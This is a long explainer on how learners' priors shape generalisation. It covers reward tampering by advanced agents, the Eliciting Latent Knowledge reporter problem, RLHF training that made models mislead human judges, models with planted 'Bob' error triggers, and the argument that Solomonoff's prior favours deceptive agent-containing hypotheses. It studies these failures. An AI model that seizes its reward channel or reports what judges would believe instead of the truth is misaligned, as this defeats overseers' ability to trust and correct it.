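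An agent that has survived 500 steps can reasonably infer that its world is safe if it was equally likely to be in either world, because only one agent in 152 survives that long in the dangerous one. But an agent that is in the dangerous world can never get the evidence that would correct this belief. Survival also doesn't reduce an agent's fear of dangers it avoids. If it never jumps off a cliff, it gets no evidence that jumping is safe.

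Damage short of death is harder to represent, because observations keep arriving and no probability is missing. AIXI plans as if it will always choose well later, even after damage to its hardware that would prevent this. It can model a world in which its commands no longer reach its arms, and that may be enough to make it protect its hardware if it has seen the effects of harmless tampering. Without such experience, it may have no reason to avoid dropping an anvil on itself.

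In Bensinger's dialogue *The Problem with AIXI*, a defender of AIXI suggests training the agent to fear danger. Designers could lower its reward as it lifts an anvil over its head, and reward it for moving away from the rim of a volcano. The agent would then avoid these dangers without understanding them. But the designers would have to think of every danger in advance or trust the agent to generalise from the ones they taught it, and how it generalises depends on the prior they were trying to work around.

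Another approach is to have the agent predict its own actions as well as its observations. Wyeth and Hutter analyse a version of AIXI that does this with one universal prior over both. In their simplest test, the reward always equals the action just taken. The theorem about copied symbols implies that, for some sequences of actions, this agent never reliably learns the rule. Rescaling the probabilities fixes this in deterministic worlds, but whether it does so in random ones is an open question. The proof uses actions chosen by an adversary, so the failure might never occur when the agent chooses its own actions.

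Wyeth and Hutter prefer a version that gives the agent and its hypotheses access to the same special oracle, so that a world containing the agent can be among its hypotheses. This version still needs unlimited computing power, and they say it is unclear how the agent would treat improvements to itself. Commenters on *Solomonoff Cartesianism* propose instead that the agent work out what would follow, in every universe it considers, if its decision procedure gave a certain output. Such an agent could notice that an anvil would destroy something that depends on its decisions. Critics reply that the agent would first need a way to recognise its own computation inside a model of the universe.

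### Reward as a signal

In *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022), Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne imagine a box that displays a number from 0 to 1 showing how well the world is going. A camera reads the number and sends it to an agent as its reward. The agent can model the reward as the number on the box (the distal model) or as the number the camera reads (the proximal model). Both models fit the agent's history perfectly as long as nothing has blocked the camera's view. If the agent puts a card with "1" written on it in front of the camera, only the proximal model predicts a reward of 1.

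Here the strange model, the proximal one, is true, since the reward does come through the camera. It is wrong only as a description of what the designers wanted. Neither model is obviously simpler, but the agent can have reason to test the proximal model even if that model is the less probable one. Suppose the agent earns 0.6 per step honestly, would earn 1 per step with the card in place if the proximal model is true, and has 1,000 steps left. The possible gain is then 400, so a test that uses up 0.1 of reward is worthwhile whenever the proximal model has a probability above 1 in 4,000. To prevent the test, the prior would have to favour the distal model by about 12 bits, or about 22 bits with a million steps left.

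Cohen and his co-authors conclude that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably take control of its reward, with catastrophic results. It could keep making its control more secure by using more energy and other resources, which people also need. The argument has six assumptions:

- The agent generates hypotheses at least as well as a person does.
- It understands the costs and benefits of learning and acts on them.
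- It has no large inductive bias towards the distal model.
- The test is cheap according to both models.
- If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it.
- A sufficiently advanced agent can beat less capable opponents if winning is possible.

The third assumption can be challenged, because a bias of 12 or 22 bits toward the distal model is not large, and designers might be able to supply it if they knew how to describe that model to the agent. But accidents can test the distal model without a deliberate experiment. If dirt on the lens makes a 3 look like an 8 and the agent gets the higher reward, that is strong evidence against the distal model, and enough such accidents will overcome any finite bias.

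Alex Turner makes a different objection in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He argues that reward in training strengthens the habits of thought that led to it, and that the resulting system need not aim at reward. This is a strong objection to assuming that the argument applies to every trained neural network, but it doesn't apply to AIXI, which chooses actions by predicted reward, or to any system built to plan the same way.

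### Answering as the judge would

People can also train a system to answer questions, using human judgements as the signal. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), from the non-profit Alignment Research Center, describes the resulting problem. In its main example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the vault's camera will show. A second component, the reporter, reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People train the reporter on cases where they are confident of the answer.

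The designers want a direct model, which translates the predictor's internal information about the diamond into answers. An indirect model instead predicts what a person watching the footage would believe. Both answer correctly when the footage is reliable, but they differ if a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. The indirect model then answers that the diamond is still there, even if the predictor's internal state contains all the details of the theft.

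The indirect model needs a description of human judgement, which isn't simple. But the direct model needs a translation between the predictor's internal variables and human concepts, which may take even more bits if the predictor represents the world in an unfamiliar way. Mistakes by the judges also favour the indirect model. If they wrongly label 100 of 10,000 training answers, a direct model that treats these mistakes as random noise needs about 808 extra bits to account for them, while a perfect model of the judges needs none. The training data can therefore favour the wrong model, whereas the data before T in the pump example favoured neither.

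The Alignment Research Center considered several remedies, including penalties for long or slow programs, and described how each might fail. These were worst-case thought experiments, but later experiments have tested parts of the problem. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave people a few minutes to judge a language model's answers before and after training that rewarded answers people would approve of. The training didn't make the model better at the tasks, but people accepted its wrong answers more often, by about 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming problems. This is what one would expect from an indirect model, though it doesn't show that the system contained a model of a judge.

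Other researchers have tried to read the truth from a network's internal state. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Collin Burns and colleagues searched for an internal feature that gives a statement and its negation opposite truth values. Their method was about 4 percentage points more accurate on average than asking the models directly. But in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues proved that features unrelated to truth can meet the same condition. When they added a character's opinion to the text, the method could pick out that opinion instead of the right answer.

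In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Alex Mallen and colleagues trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the text. Their best method for reading the models' internal state recovered 89% of the gap in performance between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those used to develop it. This is encouraging evidence that a network can keep the right answer while giving a wrong one. But the researchers had planted the errors and could check every answer, which nobody could do in the case of the undetected theft.

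### Strange or merely unfamiliar

A defender of simplicity priors could say that "strange" only means unfamiliar. Quantum mechanics also seemed absurd, and a prior that penalised absurdity would have made physicists slower to accept it. Rathmanner and Hutter argue that, for purely practical purposes, only predictions matter, since a model is useful for the decisions it supports and scientists often replace models anyway. By this standard, a bizarre model that predicts correctly is no worse than a familiar one.

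Some strange models are harmless. Bertrand Russell pointed out that the world could have begun five minutes ago, complete with memories and fossils. A learner that believes this will build the same bridges and prescribe the same medicines as one that believes the ordinary model, provided the two models have the same laws from now on. Believing that a halting oracle is really a fast computer is nearly as harmless if nobody asks about programs that run past the computer's limit.

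Other strange models change the learner's predictions about situations it hasn't yet tested, such as a pump after day T, a falling anvil or a card in front of the camera. As with AIXI's dogmatic prior, past accurate forecasts don't show that these predictions are right.

People also care about things that no observation would reveal. Suppose a thief swaps the diamond for a fake so good that nobody will ever notice. A model with the real diamond and a model with the fake then predict the same future observations, but the owner has lost the diamond in only one of them. The planner and reward pairs discussed earlier raise a similar problem, because they predict identical behaviour but differ in what they imply the person wants. Such differences don't matter for a machine that only forecasts observations, but they determine whether a machine that has to protect the diamond has succeeded.

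A dangerous model can look ordinary. The pump model put the chance of failure at one in a million when it was really one in a thousand, yet an engineer would have found nothing odd in it.

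## The argument that a simplicity prior favours models containing agents

The reporter in the diamond vault could pass its tests by modelling a human judge instead of the diamond. A more extreme possibility is that a hypothesis in Solomonoff's prior predicts the learner's data by describing agents who have decided to reproduce those data.

A direct model describes the process that produces the data. For a camera on a roof, it would cover the weather, the street and the lens. An indirect model describes an agent or predictor that reproduces the camera's pictures, and uses that output as its own predictions. Both models can fit every picture taken so far.

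An indirect model can be a shorter program than a direct one. Mark Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, imagines a version of Python in which the programmer must type every character ten times. The language also has a command that runs quoted text, typed normally, as ordinary Python. The shortest way to write almost any long program is therefore to call that command once and put the rest in quotation marks. Similarly, if the learner's language needs a long program to describe its data directly, the shortest program that fits the data may describe a better predictor and use its predictions. If that predictor is an agent with its own aims, the hypothesis may be malign, meaning that it predicts well until a false prediction would serve those aims.

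Paul Christiano argued in 2016 that malign hypotheses probably dominate Solomonoff's prior when someone uses it to make an important decision. Xu's version fills in the details. The argument has five premises:

1. Some very short programs describe rich worlds that follow simple laws for a very long time.
2. Agents arise in some of these worlds.
3. Some of these agents want to influence people in other worlds who make decisions with the prior.
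4. They can work out what data those people will feed into it, and can write the same data, followed by predictions of their own choosing, in a place from which a short program reads its output.
5. The resulting program is shorter than the best direct model of the data.

If all five are true, the posterior favours the agents' program, and the learner ends up predicting whatever the agents want it to predict.

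The argument doesn't require anyone to run the agents' world. The prior is a sum over programs, and what a program prints depends on what happens in the world it describes. Xu gives the example of a program that simulates our universe and, from the year 2100, prints a 1 every hour if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and a 0 if there isn't. People could change the program's output by moving the iron, but this would change the prior only very slightly, because the program is long and so has almost no weight. Agents who wanted more influence would look for places that take fewer bits to specify and write there.

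### How short a world with agents could be

Xu estimates the description length of such a world using Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. Programmers have written its rules in 6 to 96 bytes, depending on the language. Xu allows another 8 bytes for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and 2 bytes for an instruction to read one cell at intervals. With the 6-byte rules, the total is about 16 bytes, or 128 bits. Xu considers 10 to 1,000 bytes a reasonable range.

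The starting pattern is the weakest part of this estimate. Eight bytes can specify a square of 64 cells. A pattern of 10 live cells can grow forever, and one of 12 can copy itself in a related game, but nobody has shown that anything intelligent would evolve from a square that size.

Xu compares these figures with the roughly one million bytes of information that a learner would probably have by the time anyone used it for an important decision. By that comparison, the agents seem to add little length, but this doesn't show that their program is shorter than the direct model. Both programs have to reproduce the same million bytes, so the difference between their lengths is what matters.

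### Counting the bits

Let $u$ be the number of bits needed to describe the user's world, and $c$ the number needed to locate the user's data within it, for instance by pointing to one camera on one planet. Let $v$ be the number of bits for a world in which agents arise, and $r$ the number for an instruction that reads from a place they control. Suppose a fraction $2^{-w}$ of such agents try to influence the prior, and they give a fraction $2^{-t}$ of their effort to this user's data. Then

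$$L_{\text{direct}}=u+c,\qquad L_{\text{agents}}=v+r+w+t,$$

$$\frac{P(\text{agents})}{P(\text{direct})}=2^{\,L_{\text{direct}}-L_{\text{agents}}}.$$

As long as both hypotheses predict the data perfectly, these are the posterior odds as well as the prior odds.

The numbers in the following table are invented. For the argument to hold, the prior must also favour models containing agents over the model in the last row. That model searches simple worlds for data that someone is about to use in an important decision, and prints those data without any agent choosing what comes next.

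| Hypothesis | Bits | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Direct model | 400 for the world, 300 to locate the camera | 700 |
| Agents | 400 for their world, 100 to read their signal, 10 for the choice to send it, 150 for the choice of this user | 660 |
| Search for important data | 480 for the search, 150 for the choice of this user | 630 |

With these numbers, the prior favours the model containing agents over the direct model by 40 bits, or about a trillion to 1. If reading the agents' signal took 160 bits instead of 100, the prior would favour the direct model by 20 bits, or about a million to 1. Nobody can estimate these quantities to within 60 bits.

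The agents' advantage comes from $t$ being smaller than $c$. A direct model has to pick out the camera from every place in the universe that a program could read, including the insides of stars. The agents can ignore places whose data doesn't feed into anyone's decisions. If only one readable stream of data in a quadrillion feeds into an important decision, ignoring the others saves them about 50 bits. Xu suggests that the agents can also save bits by considering only users whose universal machine happens to make the agents' own world simple. He guesses that this is true of one world in a million to one in a billion, which saves another 20 to 30 bits.

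These savings are called the "anthropic update" because they come from reasoning about what kind of observer would make these observations. Solomonoff's prior doesn't include this reasoning. Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, explains that the prior has no bias towards data that reach a computer, because none of its hypotheses treats the learner as a machine inside the world it predicts. The same omission keeps AIXI from foreseeing that a falling anvil could destroy it, and it means that agents in a simulated world may start with a better prior than the learner does.

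But a program can also include the anthropic update without any agents, as the search in the last row of the table does. The search program and the agents' program both have to pick this user from among the important cases, so $t$ cancels, and the search program is shorter if describing the search takes fewer bits than $v+r+w$. One sceptic put the search at 30 bits and the agents' side at 96: 18 for agents to arise, 18 for the program not to have started printing before then, 40 for the agents to guess where to write, 15 for them to decide to imitate important data and 5 for them to decide to deceive.

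Defenders reply that agents can make their signals conspicuous, and that a program looking for conspicuous signals should be simpler than one that must recognise an important decision. The sceptic accepts that this would narrow the gap, and guesses the two kinds of search might be within 8 to 15 bits of each other. Even a gap of 8 bits means odds of 256 to 1, so the dispute over the fifth premise depends on differences much smaller than the uncertainty in anyone's estimates.

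The conclusion is easy to prove for some universal machines, because a designer can build a malign program into the machine and give it a length of 1 bit, just as the odd computer described earlier had "green until 2030, then blue" built in. It is still a conjecture for machines that people would call natural, and nobody has calculated the program lengths for any of them.

### Whether the agents would bother

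The third premise requires agents to spend resources on worlds they can never visit. Wyeth suspects that caring about such worlds is a philosophical mistake. Working out how other worlds will use the prior would also take an enormous amount of computation, which the agents could spend on things they value in their own world. Xu replies that the computation needed is roughly fixed while the number of worlds to influence is very large, so the effort might still be worthwhile.

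The argument doesn't require most agents to agree. If one civilisation in a thousand tried, $w$ would be only 10 bits. More generally, Xu notes that the argument needs only one suitable world that is simple enough, so a condition that rules out most worlds adds bits to the agents' hypothesis without refuting it.

Rival agents might cancel each other out because they would want different things. Xu answers that the simplest of their worlds might outweigh all the others, since each extra bit halves a world's weight. Even a hundred equally influential groups could share the opportunities if each acted on any given decision with 1% probability. If they chose independently, exactly one group would act about 37% of the time, and more than one would act about 26%.

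Another objection is that the agents can be manipulated too if they use something like the universal prior to work out where they are. In that case they would all be better off if nobody manipulated anyone, so agents who expect others to reason as they do might refrain. This objection holds only if manipulators and victims are alike, because a civilisation that had stopped relying on such a prior would have nothing to lose by manipulating one that still did.

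### Whether the agents could send a message

Agents inside a program can study their own world but can't see how the program turns that world into output. For every program that prints a 1 when a certain cell is alive, an equally short one prints a 0 when that cell is alive. Critics conclude that the agents could not deliberately make a particular prediction more likely.

The defenders answer that the agents would first write out the user's past data. Suppose they write 0110 because the user has seen 0110, and then add a 1 because they want the user to expect a 1. A program that reads their marks the wrong way round prints 10010. This contradicts the user's first observation, so Bayes' rule eliminates that program and leaves those that read the marks as the agents intended. The agents therefore lose about one bit here by not knowing the code. This seems right, but it doesn't settle the size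 of $r$, the number of bits it takes to read from the place where they write. They can reduce $r$ by writing the same message in many places, and they can choose places that a short instruction would pick out.

Timing is also a problem, because a program that prints a cell's state from the first moment will have printed a great many symbols before any agent exists. The direct model faces a similar difficulty, since the camera doesn't exist for the first few billion years either. Some very large numbers have short descriptions, so "start after a very long time" may add few bits to the program. The program could also start printing only when a pattern that never occurs naturally appears, which would give the agents as long as they liked to prepare. Wyeth, crediting Abram Demski, still counts late starting times as an obstacle, because specifying a late enough moment may take too many bits.

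The most serious objection is that Solomonoff's prior is uncomputable. The agents live in a computable world, so they can't run the prior or simulate a world where somebody else runs it. Anyone they can simulate is using a computable substitute, and people who want answers in a reasonable time would choose one that favours fast programs or cuts off slow ones. The agents' program is extremely slow because it has to run a whole universe, including the parts that have nothing to do with the message. So although the agents can influence Solomonoff's prior, the substitutes that people use may give their program no weight.

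Even without this difference in speed, the agents would struggle to predict the user by exact simulation. They would have to simulate a learner that runs many programs, one of which contains the agents themselves. The simulated copy of the agents would run far more slowly than the original, so the simulation would never catch up with the present, and the agents could not use it to see what they are about to do.

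Defenders reply that the agents don't need an exact simulation. One of ten experts advising a government can often guess what will make officials trust an adviser without building a copy of the government. The agents might similarly use general reasoning to work out which kinds of worlds use such priors and what data those worlds feed into them. Reflective oracles, a kind of mathematical device, also let programs make consistent predictions about one another even when each depends on the others. But consistency may not be enough to convey a message. If an agent always does the opposite of what the oracle predicts, the only consistent prediction is a probability of one half.

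Nobody has written down a formal model in which the agents' message reaches the users of the prior. The objection doesn't prove that such a model is impossible, but it is more damaging than the others because extra bits can't overcome it. If no computable agent can reason well enough about those users, having more worlds doesn't help.

### Wyeth's change of mind

Wyeth originally rejected the argument because he thought the universal prior's conclusions were sound. If it assigned a high probability to being in a simulation whose owners might interfere, he thought people should take that possibility seriously too. He changed his mind when he came to see the prior's lack of a bias towards data that reach a computer as a mistake that agents might be able to exploit.

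He calls the user's world Predictoria and the agents' world Adversaria. Wei Dai had set out the comparison between them in a reply to one of Wyeth's earlier posts, and Wyeth quotes it. Suppose both worlds have the same laws $P$ but start differently, and that Adversaria runs a trillion simulations of Predictoria. The lengths are then

$$K(P)+K(\text{start of Predictoria}\mid P)+K(\text{location of the planet}),$$

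$$K(P)+K(\text{start of Adversaria}\mid P)+K(\text{location of one simulation}).$$

If the second and third terms are about the same in both lines, each simulation has about as much weight as the real planet, and together the simulations outweigh it by a trillion to 1, or 40 bits. The agents and their simulations don't add any further length, because they develop from Adversaria's starting conditions.

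This depends heavily on the last term. If Adversaria is a trillion times larger than Predictoria, locating any one simulation may take 40 more bits than locating the planet, and the advantage disappears. But the simulations may be easier to find than the planet, because Adversaria runs them only for important decision-makers and its laws have already produced intelligent life. Wyeth thinks these facts supply most of the information needed to locate the learner, so he no longer considers the argument obviously flawed.

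Dai also explains how the simulators could keep their weight as time passes. After interfering in one simulation and watching the result, they could stop it and reuse its computers for a new simulation that matches everything Predictoria has seen. An uneventful day would rule out the simulations with an intervention that day, but others would replace them.

Wyeth replies that a complete hypothesis also has to specify when the simulators intervene. At most about a million moments can have descriptions of 20 bits or fewer, so moments with short descriptions become rarer over time. Predictoria should eventually learn that it isn't in this kind of simulation. But this could take a very long time, and the danger would remain greatest at important moments, which tend to have short descriptions.

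Wyeth lists many conditions. Adversaria must be simple, and intelligent life must evolve there quickly, without the program describing that life explicitly. Its inhabitants must care a great deal about other universes, have a lot of spare computing power and perhaps coordinate with other worlds that are trying the same thing. Predictoria must be computable and preferably simple, yet able to reason about Adversaria. Even if all these conditions hold, Wyeth thinks Adversaria would have no overwhelming advantage at the start and would lose probability over time. He guesses that the universal prior isn't malign in practice.

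He compares the argument to one for the existence of God: I was unlikely to be a thinking being rather than a rock, so perhaps a thinking being made the universe and takes an interest in me. Most people would reject that argument because they don't start by treating themselves as a random piece of the universe, but Solomonoff's prior does something close to that.

### A version without Solomonoff's prior

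David Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, claims that a more general argument can replace the one based on Solomonoff induction. The following version doesn't depend on program lengths. Suppose an AI system that advises a government comes to believe that other civilisations run a thousand simulations of each civilisation that faces a certain decision. The system's data would look the same in the real civilisation and in every simulation. If it gives each of these cases equal weight, it should be about 99.9% sure that it is in a simulation, where the simulators control what happens next.

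This is easier to follow and avoids the problem of agents reasoning about an uncomputable prior, but it changes what could go wrong. The adviser's conclusion is an error only if it is mistaken about how many simulations there are or how to weight them. Solomonoff's prior, by contrast, could give the agents a high probability even if no simulation exists, because their weight depends only on the length of their program.

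Some commenters on Wyeth's post treat this as a problem about decisions. They argue that simulators gain something only if the learner responds to them, and so would have no reason to simulate a learner known to ignore them. Others answer that the learner encounters a malign hypothesis as part of its own forecast, not as a threat. The forecast might be that most of the available actions will end in disaster, and the learner can't choose an action without some forecast. The second group is clearly right about a pure predictor, which has no policy of ignoring anyone. A system that can examine where its forecasts come from might be able to refuse to respond to the simulators.

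### When a hypothesis spends its errors

With the invented numbers above, the log-loss bound means the learner loses at most 700 bits more than the direct model, however many malign hypotheses the prior contains.

A malign hypothesis would need extra bits if it had to state the date of its first false prediction, as the pump model whose law changes on day T does. Honest predictors would then seem always to be simpler than malign ones. Xu replies that the program describes a world and contains no instruction to deceive. The agents who arise in that world decide when to deceive by studying the user. The date therefore adds few bits to the program, or none, even if it would take many bits to write down.

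Suppose the learner considers only the direct model and the agents' program, and favours the agents' program by 40 bits. The agents predict perfectly for ten years and then make a false prediction with certainty. The learner gives the true outcome a probability of about one in a trillion and loses 40 bits when it occurs. That outcome refutes the agents' program, so the learner relies on the direct model from then on, and its total loss is far below 700 bits. But if the false prediction was that a reactor would stay cool without its pumps, the learner may have switched the pumps off before it discovered the error.

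The agents could also spread out their errors. If they give the true outcome a probability of about 1/1,000 each time, each error reduces their advantage by 10 bits, and they can make four before the odds are even. Collecting more data beforehand doesn't help, because the agents can keep predicting correctly for as long as the learner keeps checking. They could also make false predictions about actions that the learner then avoids, so nobody would find out they were false.

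The bound protects the learner when no single error matters much, but it guarantees almost nothing if one mistake can be fatal. In a deterministic world, Rathmanner and Hutter's limit for a penalty of 700 bits is about 485 expected mistakes. If each mistake costs at most £1, the learner's expected total loss from all its bad hypotheses is at most about £485, however long it runs.

One can therefore accept the argument and still think it has little practical importance. *Malign Prior Arguments*, by abramdemski, lists a 2022 post by Charlie Steiner whose title states this position: *The Solomonoff prior is malign. It's not a big deal.* The position is reasonable for a learner whose mistakes do little harm, or for anyone who thinks nobody will ever use such a prior. Assessing the second reason requires examining learners that people could build.

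### Computable learners

A learner that can be run in practice has to limit its hypotheses. One commenter on Wyeth's post proposes giving equal weight to every program up to a certain length and stopping each one after a fixed number of steps. This learner is computable in principle, and a similar error bound holds for the programs within its limits. A strict time limit would exclude both Adversaria and a complete simulation of the learner's own universe, because simulating a universe takes too long.

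Direct models in such a learner would therefore be approximations, like most of science. Indirect models would also survive if they were fast enough. A program could describe a compact, efficient predictor without describing a universe around it. If that predictor had its own aims, it could wait for a good moment to make a false prediction, as the agents in Adversaria could. The error bound doesn't rule this out, because one well-timed error uses very little of the total error the bound allows, though the commenters disagree on this point.

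This version replaces the premises about other universes with the claim that a learner searching for good programs will find a predictor with aims of its own before an equally good one without them. That predictor would have to outperform the learner's other hypotheses while using the same amount of computation. If the learner already used its computing power as well as possible, no predictor could do this, but practical learning methods are rarely that efficient. The bit counts for Solomonoff's prior don't show how often an efficient predictor would have aims, and the frequency may vary between learning methods.

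## The implicit prior of a neural network

Most of the powerful learners in use today are neural networks, and nobody writes down a prior for them. A network is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed pattern called its architecture. Training by gradient descent starts from random parameters and changes them in many small steps, each meant to reduce the error on the data. A large network can usually fit the same data with many different parameter settings, which give different predictions on new cases. The architecture, the random starting point and the training method together determine which of these settings training reaches, so they act as an implicit prior.

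For sequences, the conversion described in the first section makes this exact, because it turns the predictions of a network retrained after each symbol into a prior. Researchers more often use a definition based on random parameters. They draw parameters as if training were about to begin and ask how often each function $f$ comes up:

$$P(f)=\Pr_{w\sim\text{initialisation}}\big[\text{the network with parameters } w \text{ computes } f\big].$$

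Discarding the draws that don't fit the data would apply Bayes' rule. Gradient descent instead starts from a single draw and adjusts it, so it can add its own bias, which this definition leaves out.

A single artificial neuron with two yes-or-no inputs is enough to show such a prior. Each input is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", and the neuron answers "yes" when $w_1x_1+w_2x_2+b$ is positive. For the table, $w_1$, $w_2$ and $b$ are assumed to come from the same bell curve centred on 0.

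| Function | Share of random parameter settings |
|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 27.7% |
| Always "no" | 27.7% |
| Copy the first input | 4.8% |
| "Yes" only if both inputs are "yes" | 1.5% |
| "Yes" if exactly one input is "yes" | 0% |

There are 16 possible functions, so a uniform prior would give each about 6%. Suppose the training data include every combination except two yeses, and the right answer is "no" each time. Only "always no" and "yes only if both" fit the data, and the prior favours "always no" by 19 to 1. No parameter setting computes the function in the last row, so this neuron can't learn it from any data, though a network with a second layer could. The prior also depends on the distribution of the starting parameters. If $b$ came from a much wider bell curve than the weights, the two constant functions would have nearly all the probability.

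### A bias towards simple functions

Mingard and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of prior in larger networks. According to Sterkenburg, they drew random parameters for networks that compute yes-or-no functions and compared each function's probability with its complexity. The probabilities roughly followed $2^{-\tilde K(f)}$, where $\tilde K(f)$ is a complexity measure based on Lempel-Ziv compression, which shortens a string by replacing repeated stretches with references to earlier ones. The pattern held for different ways of drawing the parameters.

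Such a bias can make a simple function far more probable than it would be under a uniform prior. Seven yes-or-no inputs have 128 combinations, so there are $2^{128}$ possible functions, and a uniform prior would give each a probability of $2^{-128}$. With the bias, a function with a complexity of 30 bits would instead have a probability of around $2^{-30}$, or one in a billion. Mingard and colleagues suggest that networks generalise well because this preference for simple functions matches the simplicity of real data.

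However, this bias is toward simplicity by the Lempel-Ziv measure, which can differ from simplicity under Solomonoff's prior. A short program can print the binary digits of pi, but a compressor that relies on repetition can shorten them almost not at all. A function whose outputs followed those digits would therefore be simple under Solomonoff's prior but close to maximally complex by the Lempel-Ziv measure. The example supports Sterkenburg's objection to treating the bias as a stand-in for a universal prior.

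In 2024, Goldblum and colleagues argued that real datasets tend to be simple and that networks are biased towards simplicity too. They reported that language models favour simple sequences even before training. In the same year, Grau-Moya and colleagues tried to approximate Solomonoff's predictor by training networks to predict the output of programs run on universal machines. Their results suggested that networks can learn quite general prediction strategies this way. But Putnam's argument implies that every such network will still fail to predict some computable patterns. The choice of machine also determines which patterns appear often in the training data.

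### Why some functions fill more of the parameter space

Singular learning theory, based on theorems by the statistician Sumio Watanabe, gives one reason why a network might favour some functions over others. The reason involves the share of parameter settings whose expected loss per observation is within about $1/n$ of the best setting's, where $n$ is the number of observations. As $n$ grows, this share shrinks roughly like $n^{-\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is called the learning coefficient. In an ordinary statistical model with $d$ parameters, $\lambda=d/2$. The coefficient can be much smaller if many parameter settings compute the same function.

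Two models with the same number of parameters can have very different penalties. Suppose each model has two parameters, $a$ and $b$, each drawn uniformly from between −1 and 1. In the first model, both must be near 0, and the excess loss is $a^2+b^2$. In the second, only their product matters, as when a signal passes through one weight and then another, and the excess loss is $(ab)^2$. With 10,000 observations, about one setting in 12,700 is good enough in the first model, a penalty of 13.6 bits, compared with about one in 18 in the second, a penalty of 4.2 bits.

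Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, connect this coefficient to Solomonoff's prior. For any Bayesian model that meets certain conditions of computability and smoothness, they construct one program that draws parameters from the model's prior, adding binary digits as it goes, and prints random data accordingly. The probability that this program gives to any dataset is within a factor of about 5.2 of the Bayesian model's. Solomonoff's distribution $M$ includes the program, so under Watanabe's conditions, for independent observations $X^n$,

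$$-\ln M(X^n)\;\le\; nL_n(w_0)+\lambda\ln n-(m-1)\ln\ln n+O(1).$$

Here $nL_n(w_0)$ is the total loss of the best parameter setting, and $m$ is a whole number that corrects the rate (1 in the first model above and 2 in the second). The last term covers the length of the model's description and doesn't grow with the data.

The bound guarantees that Solomonoff's predictor does at least about as well as the Bayesian model, but it doesn't imply that functions with a small $\lambda$ have short programs. It also applies only to exact Bayesian learning, so extending it to a network trained by gradient descent requires a further argument.

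### A network that predicts orbits without Newton's law

A preference for simple functions doesn't guarantee that a network will find the structure people have in mind. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test for this, called an inductive bias probe. The researchers first choose a "state", the set of facts the answers should depend on. For planets under Newton's theory, these are the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. They then create many small datasets whose answers depend only on the state, train a separate copy of the network on each, and look at how each copy generalizes to new inputs.

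The probe tests whether inputs with the same state get the same answers, and whether inputs with different states tend to get different ones. It doesn't test whether each copy is right, because many functions fit a small dataset. For numerical answers, the probe compares the copies with an "oracle", a simple learner that receives the true state.

For the main experiment, Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a network with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions were very accurate. One step ahead, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that leaves every planet where it was. They then made 100 datasets of 100 examples each and applied the probe. The network often gave similar answers for orbits with very different states and different answers for orbits with nearly the same state.

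Vafa and colleagues also trained the network to predict gravitational force. Newton's law makes the force between a planet and its sun proportional to $m_1m_2/r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their masses and $r$ is the distance between them. When trained on the true force at 1% of the points in our own solar system, the network predicted the rest poorly. They then trained it on the size of the force in thousands of simulated systems and summarised its predictions using symbolic regression, an automatic search for a formula that fits. They repeated the search on five random samples.

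| Sample | Formula recovered from the network's predictions |
|---|---|
| 1 | $\left[\sin\!\left(\frac{1}{\sin(r-0.24)}\right)+1.45\right]\times\frac{1}{1/r+m_2}$ |
| 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ |
| 3 | $\cos(\sin(0.48/m_1))$ |
| 4 | $\sin(r+8569.2+1/m_1)$ |
| 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ |

Three of the formulas don't include distance. An oracle that used the two most similar examples, judged by the true state, led to Newton's law in all five samples, so the task was feasible for a learner with the right notion of similarity.

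Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it builds a different law for each sample. But all five formulas come from the same trained network's predictions. A more cautious reading is that no short formula fits those predictions, so each search returned whatever suited its sample. On either reading, the network wasn't using Newton's law. An easier version, with only two bodies of similar mass and some answers from every test orbit, also gave a wrong formula, proportional to $m_1e^{-r}$.

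A smaller test used three large language models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro), whose training text includes plenty of physics. Each received a planet's positions and 10 of 450 force values, without being told that the values were forces, and had to fill in the other 440. Most of the results were poor. The test covered only five solar systems and models from 2025, so it is weak evidence about language models in general.

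### What the game-playing networks kept

Vafa and colleagues got a clearer picture of what networks learn instead by applying the same probe to Othello, a board game in which the state is the position of the pieces. They trained the networks only on lists of moves. The move the networks rated most likely was legal more than 99% of the time, but the probe found only a weak tendency to treat different move sequences that led to the same board alike.

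The networks tended to group boards that allow the same next moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained one to reconstruct the board, it often got pieces wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves. Two such boards are equivalent for the task of naming a legal next move, so training did little to make the network separate them.

The networks had still learned something useful about the board. A transformer (the architecture behind most language models) first trained to predict moves could tell which player had more pieces 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one trained on that question from scratch. Across the five architectures tested, networks that did better on the probe also tended to do better on new questions of this sort. So a network with a low score doesn't rely consistently on the state, but it may still have learned a good deal about it.

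### How a change of design changes the law

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the orbit result partly to how the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own random code, so the network had to learn from data that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network had learned this only roughly. In its internal codes, a circular orbit became four blurred clusters, and a network without accurate distances can't compute a force that depends on distance.

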